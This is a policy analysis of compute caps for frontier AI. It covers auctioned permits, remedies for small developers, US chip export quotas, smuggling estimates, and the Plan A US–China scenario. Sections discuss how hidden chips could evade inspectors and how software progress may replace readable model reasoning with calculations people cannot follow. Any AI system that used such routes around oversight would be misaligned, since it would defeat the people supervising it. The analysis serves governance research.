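Iceland gave boat owners free fishing quotas in 1984, based on their recent catches, and made the quotas fully tradable in 1990. The ten largest companies' share of the quota grew from roughly a quarter in the early 1990s to about half around two decades later. Newcomers had to buy or rent quota from people who had paid nothing for it. Iceland eventually limited each company to 12% of the total.

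Alaska's halibut fishery had much stricter limits from the start of its quota system in 1995. One person could usually hold no more than about 0.5% to 1.5% of the quota, depending on the area, and many later buyers had to be on board when their quota was fished. The number of boats still fell from about 3,450 in 1994 to 1,600 by the end of the decade, but no giant company took over.

Much of this consolidation was intentional, because the fisheries had far more boats than they needed. Fewer boats also don't necessarily mean higher prices, since fishing companies often compete with imports. Frontier AI has no surplus of developers, and losing even one would noticeably weaken competition. The fisheries are good evidence that trading favours large owners and that limits on holdings can restrain them, but they don't help much in predicting how far AI would consolidate.

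### Help for small bidders in spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission has tried several ways to help small companies buy radio spectrum. In a 1994 auction of paging licences, it gave discounts to businesses owned by women and minorities. Ian Ayres and Peter Cramton estimated that the discounts raised the government's revenue by $45 million, because stronger competition forced the other bidders to pay more.

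A compute auction could benefit in the same way. In the earlier example, developer B could save $120 million by asking for one permit fewer, because C's losing bid of $40 million would then set the price. Suppose C, as a small developer, has to pay only 60% of what it bids, so it can bid up to $66.7 million. If B still asked for one permit fewer, it would save only $13 million, and the government would collect $667 million instead of $400 million, although C would still win nothing.

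The FCC's next experiment went badly. In 1996 it sold a block of mobile-phone licences that only smaller companies could buy, and let them pay over ten years. Bidders offered more than twice as much per person covered as large companies had paid for similar licences. The biggest winner, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion, paid about a tenth of it and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled NextWave's licences and sold them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had no right to cancel them. Much of the spectrum went unused in the meantime.

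Large companies have also used small ones as fronts. In an auction that ended in 2015, two little-known companies won licences for $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. Dish Network, a large satellite-television company, owned 85% of each. The FCC decided that Dish really controlled them and refused the discounts, and a court eventually upheld the decision. In 2015 the FCC also began to limit the total discount a small business could receive, starting with a cap of $150 million in its next big auction.

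### Remedies and their effect on the cap

| Remedy | Who gains most | Effect on the cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption below a threshold | Start-ups and academics | Adds compute that no permit covers | Divided runs and distillation |
| Reserved permits or discounts | Challengers | None | Front companies |
| Limit on holdings | Challengers | Same total, but smaller maximum runs | Hidden subsidiaries; unsold permits |
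| Payment over time | Challengers short of cash | None, unless a buyer trains and then defaults | Reckless bids |
| Public compute | Academics | Adds compute unless it needs permits | Small budgets |

The simplest remedy is an exemption, and the US chip rule of 2025 included one for small orders. But an exemption weakens the cap. If fifty exempt developers each trained a model just below 10^25 FLOP, they would add almost 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly half of a 10^27 cap. Each run would cost only about $14 million. The regulator could estimate this compute in advance and sell fewer permits to everyone else.

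California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) and the plan of Ball and Ramakrishnan base exemptions on a company's spending, which avoids the problem of divided runs. But a company approaching SB 27's threshold of $1 billion in research spending would have a reason to stop growing or sell itself to a competitor that the law already covers. Phasing in the duties above that threshold would help.

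Reserving permits for small developers leaves total compute unchanged, so other developers get less. If the regulator set aside two of the ten permits in the auction example, C would get two permits worth $40 million each to it, and B would lose two worth $70 million each to it. This would keep a third developer in the market but reduce the permits' total value to developers by $60 million. Because of cases like Dish's, the regulator would have to check who finances and controls each small bidder, and who gets to use the finished model.

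A limit on how many permits one company could hold would also limit the compute used to train any single model, which may matter more for safety than for competition. If permits covered 10^27 FLOP in total and no company could hold more than 25% of them, none could train a model with more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of the estimate for Grok 4. Judging by compute at the end of 2025, this limit would slightly restrict two of the five leading developers, OpenAI and DeepMind. With only four or five serious bidders, a lower limit would leave some permits unsold.

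Selling compute permits on credit is risky because a regulator can't take back a training run. When NextWave went bankrupt before it had fully paid for its spectrum licences, the FCC could at least hope to reclaim them. An AI developer could buy permits on credit, train its model and then go bankrupt, leaving creditors to sell the model. It would be safer to let small developers pay monthly, before they use each month's compute.

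Another approach is to auction compute permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that this would spread the income from AI widely but leave ownership of AI with a narrow group. The payments wouldn't help anyone enter the market.

Public compute helps people who couldn't use a permit even if they had one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. In August 2026 the NSF added a $100 million programme that will start with ten regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The NSF says the hubs will widen access to compute for researchers, students and educators. A month later the agency set up a NAIRR operations centre, which UC San Diego and UT Austin will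 run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

These programmes are useful for academic work but tiny by frontier standards. If the NSF spent the whole $100 million on chip time at $2 an hour, it would get about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than one permit covers in the auction example. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute about every 18 hours in 2026. Public compute on this scale would hardly affect a national cap, so a regulator could leave it out of the cap. A programme large enough to train frontier models would need permits like any other developer. The regulator could reserve one for it, but researchers would still need about $139 million of chip time to use that permit.

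## Can compute be rationed between countries?

A national cap on compute applies only inside the country that sets it, so developers may be able to avoid it by training abroad, and rival countries can ignore it. The United States appears to be the only government that has written detailed compute quotas for other countries. It published them in January 2025 in an export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, and dropped them four months later.

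### The US chip quotas of 2025

The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, sets out three groups of countries.

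| Group | Countries | Chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The US and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No quota |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Malaysia | 790 million units of processing performance each, about 50,000 advanced chips |
| Restricted group | China, Russia, Iran and 20 others | Almost none |

A company's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the restrictions by building in Germany.

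Processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. A limit in this unit therefore avoids the dispute about numerical precision that a limit counted in FLOP would cause.

A country in the middle group could double its quota to about 100,000 chips if its government gave the United States certain assurances. Companies could also apply for approval of their own data centres, and an approved company's chips didn't count against the host country's quota. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists security requirements for these companies, covering ownership, staff, supply chains and the protection of chips and data.

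Approved companies from partner countries faced no overall limit, but they could keep at most 25% of their AI computing power in the middle group of countries, and at most 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A US company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's own quota. Other approved companies got a separate allowance for each country. According to the White House, these allowed up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

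Small orders needed no licence, so each buyer outside the restricted group could import about 1,700 chips a year without one. Thirty buyers could have brought in as many chips as a whole country's quota. The exemption could therefore be exploited by splitting one large purchase into many small ones, much as a training threshold can be evaded by splitting up a large training run.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that restricting the whole world first and then granting exemptions gave the US leverage to make data-centre companies track their chips and report on them. This resembles a risk multiplier, since a company with better security could have more compute. But the conditions were about theft and diversion to China, so no company would have earned extra chips by showing that its models were safe.

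The rule also covered models, because a limit on chips achieves little if a company can send a finished model abroad. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

### Why the quotas never took effect

Nvidia argued that the rule would damage American leadership, and Microsoft warned that it would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers. The rule also divided countries crudely. Every middle-group country got the same quota regardless of population, so India would have had one chip for about every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. Ten EU members were partners and the other 17 were in the middle group, although the EU is a single market.

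In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the quotas would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. It promised a much simpler replacement, but Republic World (2026) reports that none had appeared by March 2026.

A draft US rule would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The conditions would have been stricter for larger orders. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. Orders of 200,000 or more might have required security guarantees or foreign investment in US data centres, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. These reports mention no limit on the total number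 of chips any country could buy, so the draft looks more like a set of conditions on purchases than a quota.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. A former official told Reuters that the decision probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to dominate AI while protecting national security. Three days later the department launched a programme to promote AI exports, which an analysis from Fudan University treats as a separate policy rather than a replacement for the draft.

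That left the controls on China, which the administration had already loosened. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that since January 2026 the agency has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that a laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and that BIS still by default refuses shipments to China from other countries.

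The January rule also caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. This is probably the closest thing to a working country quota. Because the cap is a proportion rather than a fixed amount, China may buy more of a chip whenever Americans do.

The diffusion rule never operated, so it can't show whether country quotas would have held, what they would have done to chip prices, or how many companies would have accepted the security conditions. Its text shows that officials can write one regulation that defines a workable unit, includes an exemption and ties the quantity allowed to security. Such a regulation may not last, since a new administration abandoned this one within four months of taking office.

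### Leakage under the controls on China

The older US controls on advanced chip exports to China began in October 2022, so there is some evidence of how they work in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

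Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it used court cases and press reports to count chips that had reportedly left legal supply chains. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which it adjusted to about 530,000 to account for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China sold smuggled chips and how many each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

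These controls leaked badly but had some effect. If the central estimate is right, China still had only about 9% of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so for buyers in China the controls worked partly like a tax of 50–100%.

A domestic quota would create a similar incentive to go abroad. In the earlier auction example, permits added about 50% to the cost of chip time. A developer could save that money, without smuggling anything, by training in a country that doesn't require permits. US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries over the internet, and Epoch AI's count leaves those chips out.

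The diffusion rule was meant to close this gap by requiring partner-country buyers to certify that they wouldn't rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold. Any country quota needs a similar rule about who uses the chips, in addition to limits on where they are.

### How Plan A would share out compute

If the main AI powers accepted the same limit, developers would have fewer places to go to avoid it. The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, the US–Chinese agreement whose monitoring rules critics called dystopian. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the deal delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group gives something like it a 5–20% chance of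 happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, describes how the deal would work. Chip factories would supply only licensed customers. The two governments would use sales records to find existing chips, then move almost all of them into data centres that the other side could audit. Companies could keep training models there, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models for safety research.

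Plan A also limits the growth of AI-driven industry. Countries confine it to special economic zones and let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. Each government auctions tradable permits for companies to build robots or compute, and the revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend".

In 2032, the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. If the cap has just quadrupled, 60 million of the robot permits are new. Selling them at that price would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 per American. That is in line with the dividend in Astral Codex Ten, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices, rises to $1.6 million by 2035.

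These figures depend on the US economy growing by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, with countries using the permits to keep growth to one doubling a year. In this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Anyone who doubts that AI can change the economy this much also has reason to doubt the size of the dividend, though a permit system could still operate in a slower economy.

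The compute cap is loose. Five billion H100-equivalents is more than 200 times the world's stock at the end of 2025, and fourfold growth is close to the recent growth in compute for the largest training runs, about fivefold a year. The permits would therefore do little to slow AI by themselves. The slowdown comes mainly from the capability ceiling and the ban on rapid self-improvement. The permits limit economic upheaval, keep either country from racing ahead and raise money.

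A treaty could use compute limits more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead other countries in limiting the size of training runs and banning dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems, but developers would stop making more capable ones until they could do so safely. This is the MIRI agreement whose rules for registering clusters came up earlier. It needs no auction or forecast of economic growth, but companies and governments would have to give up much more.

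### Who would get how much?

Countries that agree to a joint cap have to divide it, and there is no obvious rule for doing so. The table shows what each side would get under four possible rules. The compute figures come from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of Plan A, and the others are approximate.

| Basis for the shares | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
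| Compute before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Plan A's outcome in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

The United States would favour basing quotas on existing compute, and China would oppose this. Their positions would probably reverse for robots, since China has far more of them. Plan A cuts the US advantage in compute over China from ten to one to less than two to one. Forethought sees this as one of the plan's main dangers, because if the deal collapsed, China would be much closer to the United States in compute and would also have the published algorithms.

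Rationing is also difficult because the rest of the world has little compute. Phillips Robins et al., writing for the Carnegie Endowment, find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI sites. A cap based on existing compute would give these countries almost none and keep them at that level. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules.

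Countries have divided up something this important before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The limits held for more than a decade, but the navies competed in cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty didn't limit. Many Japanese officers resented the lower share, and Japan left when the treaty expired in 1936. Compute would be harder to divide this way because what a chip can do depends on algorithms, which are much harder to count than battleships.

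Plan A relies on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction to discourage either side from leaving the deal. The United States would build new data centres in places such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them if the US broke the deal, and China would build in Canada for the same reason. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that each country would accept a definite danger to reduce an uncertain one. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' compute for reasons unrelated to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres to be located in Canada partly because they are easy to attack.

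Forethought's strongest objection is that China might be unwilling to destroy the American sites if the United States cheats. China would expect to lose its own sites in return, along with the chip factories and robots in the special zones, which by that stage would make up most of the physical economy. The United States would also keep its head start if it had already copied its new models elsewhere. A Chinese leader might well choose to race instead, and if American leaders expect that, the threat won't deter them from cheating.

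### Undeclared chips

Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors in Plan A could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

The 1.5% may be too low. Smuggled chips alone were about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and sales records are least useful for finding them because the records list a buyer in another country. China's government could find many of these chips if it wanted to declare them, but a government that was cheating wouldn't declare them. In Plan A's favour, chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and the deal would stop new ones from being added to the hidden stock.

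Even a small share can be a lot of compute. At 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in six or seven weeks, about as much as one of today's largest training runs. Their owners would first have to gather the chips in one place or link many sites, and hide the power supply.

The estimate of a decade depends mainly on how quickly a hidden project could improve its algorithms. With 1.5% of the world's chips, the hidden project would need algorithms about 67 times as efficient to match what all the chips could do when the deal began. If efficiency improved 6-fold a year, this would take about two and a third years. At 2.5-fold a year it would take about four and a half years, and it would take a decade only if the rate were about 1.5-fold a year.

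Matching an older frontier is easier than gaining a decisive advantage, so these figures don't contradict the group's estimate. A hidden project would also have few chips for experiments, while the declared projects' compute kept growing. But Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which would help anyone with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project tries to limit that help by having declared projects improve their models mainly with more compute, which a small secret project can't copy.

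Ordinary computers could become another gap. Astral Codex Ten says that if production of consumer chips seemed likely to double, Plan A might put them under cap-and-trade as well, or require designs that can't train AI. And if algorithms improved so much that a university-sized cluster could train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer expect to find them all. Astral Codex Ten accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other would then be impossible.

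### More compute with less software progress

Plan A restricts software improvements from about 2030 but lets compute keep growing. Forethought compares this to filling a city with dry wood while holding back a fire. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then failed, developers could use all those chips to improve AI at once.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase would therefore make it 25 times (5²) as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers could also start using algorithms that were already public but that the two governments had judged too dangerous.

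The calculation extrapolates a rough rule across four orders of magnitude, so the figure for 2040 is not very reliable. But the direction is hard to dispute, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem, which is the main reason for the plan to destroy new data centres if the deal fails.

Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, at least to begin with. Countries would ban new chip factories and data centres, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would be much closer to a true compute quota. If it went badly, governments could later allow more chips, but they would find it very hard to remove chips their economies had come to depend on.

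The disadvantage is that larger models may be easier to supervise than cleverer ones. With plenty of compute, developers can use models that reason in readable text, while software improvements may replace that text with internal calculations that people can't follow. Software also leaks more easily to hidden projects. Forethought isn't sure which policy is safer, but it makes a good case for starting with the one that is easier to reverse.

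### The permits as a tax on capital

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 analysis by three economists, examines the permits as a way to share wealth. It concludes that selling permits for compute and robots, then giving everyone an equal share of the revenue, is equivalent to taxing capital and paying a basic income.

In the economists' model, production needs both thinking and physical capital, which includes compute and robots. Once AI can do all the thinking and software is abundant, physical capital becomes the scarce input, and its owners receive almost all income. The variance of people's incomes, measured relative to the average, is then proportional to

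(1 − τ)²,

where τ is the share of capital income that the government takes and pays out equally.

For example, suppose robots and chips earn $100, and one person in a group of ten owns all of them. If permits take 40% of this income and the proceeds are split equally among the ten, each person receives $4. The owner ends up with $64 and the others with $4 each. The gap falls from $100 to $60, and the variance falls to 36% (0.6²) of its original value.

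The economists expect permits to be harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital, because companies must buy them before they build anything. That is plausible if inspectors watch the zones closely. But permits are equivalent to a tax only in how income is shared. Permits also fix the amount of compute, which a tax doesn't, and a tight cap makes existing chips more valuable. If only new chips needed permits, owners of old chips would get a windfall, as companies do under grandfathering.

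The model also separates capital that a country's residents own from capital that foreigners own. If American companies own a country's data centres, much of the income would leave the country. If each government keeps the revenue from its own permits, dividing the cap between countries also decides whose citizens receive the dividend. At Plan A's prices, countries could argue more over that division than over safety.

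### Should one country act alone?

A joint cap could take years to negotiate. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in AI capabilities. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The group therefore expects a US slowdown to provide at most about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

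A slowdown gives up less of the lead than a halt. Suppose the US leads China by six months of progress at full US speed. If China would need a year to catch up after a US halt, its unaided speed is half that of the US. Suppose the US instead slows to 45% of full speed, which is roughly the effect in Gan's model of cutting research from 50% to 10% of a company's compute.

| China's unaided speed, compared with full US speed | Time to catch up if the US halts | Time to catch up if the US slows to 45% |
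|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 75% | 8 months | 20 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 11 months |

The ten-year figure is unrealistic, since China's speed wouldn't stay the same for that long. But the table shows how much depends on China's ability to progress without American help. If that ability is weak, the US could slow down a great deal and stay ahead, but if it is strong, even a moderate slowdown would use up the lead in a year or two. More smuggled or licensed chips would move China down the table.

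The AI Futures Project gives several other reasons for the US to act alone. China might follow voluntarily, since it has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if they raced to build a stronger model, China could steal it soon afterwards. If they used a slowdown to improve their security instead, the US might have a larger lead at the level of capability where it matters most. The US could also speed up again if China came close.

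The case against the United States acting alone is that its lead is short and a mistake could be permanent. The country that first builds much more capable AI could gain a lasting military advantage, and Forethought fears that Chinese dominance could end in a single global dictator. American companies would also lose customers and staff to countries without a limit. A country that has already slowed down also has less to offer in a negotiation.

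Speeding up again may be harder than the AI Futures Project suggests. The US would need to know how advanced China's secret models were, and companies that had switched their chips to serving customers would need time to restart large training runs. These problems are a strong argument against a long US halt, but a much weaker one against a pilot that limits a small share of compute and ends if China catches up.

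Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have proposed a joint cap on compute. US policy has moved towards selling more chips abroad, and in September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, but that is a much smaller step than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. Britain has too little frontier compute to offer much of a cut. It has more influence through hosting summits and testing models, and both the US and China signed the declaration on AI risks at its Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

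Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the limits. This reverses the order in Plan A and seems more practical. A domestic limit needs only one government's consent, and inspectors could use it to learn how to check compute before they have to do so in a rival's data centres. The AI Futures Project warns that without that preparation, a sudden international agreement might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips until inspectors could tell what the chips were doing.
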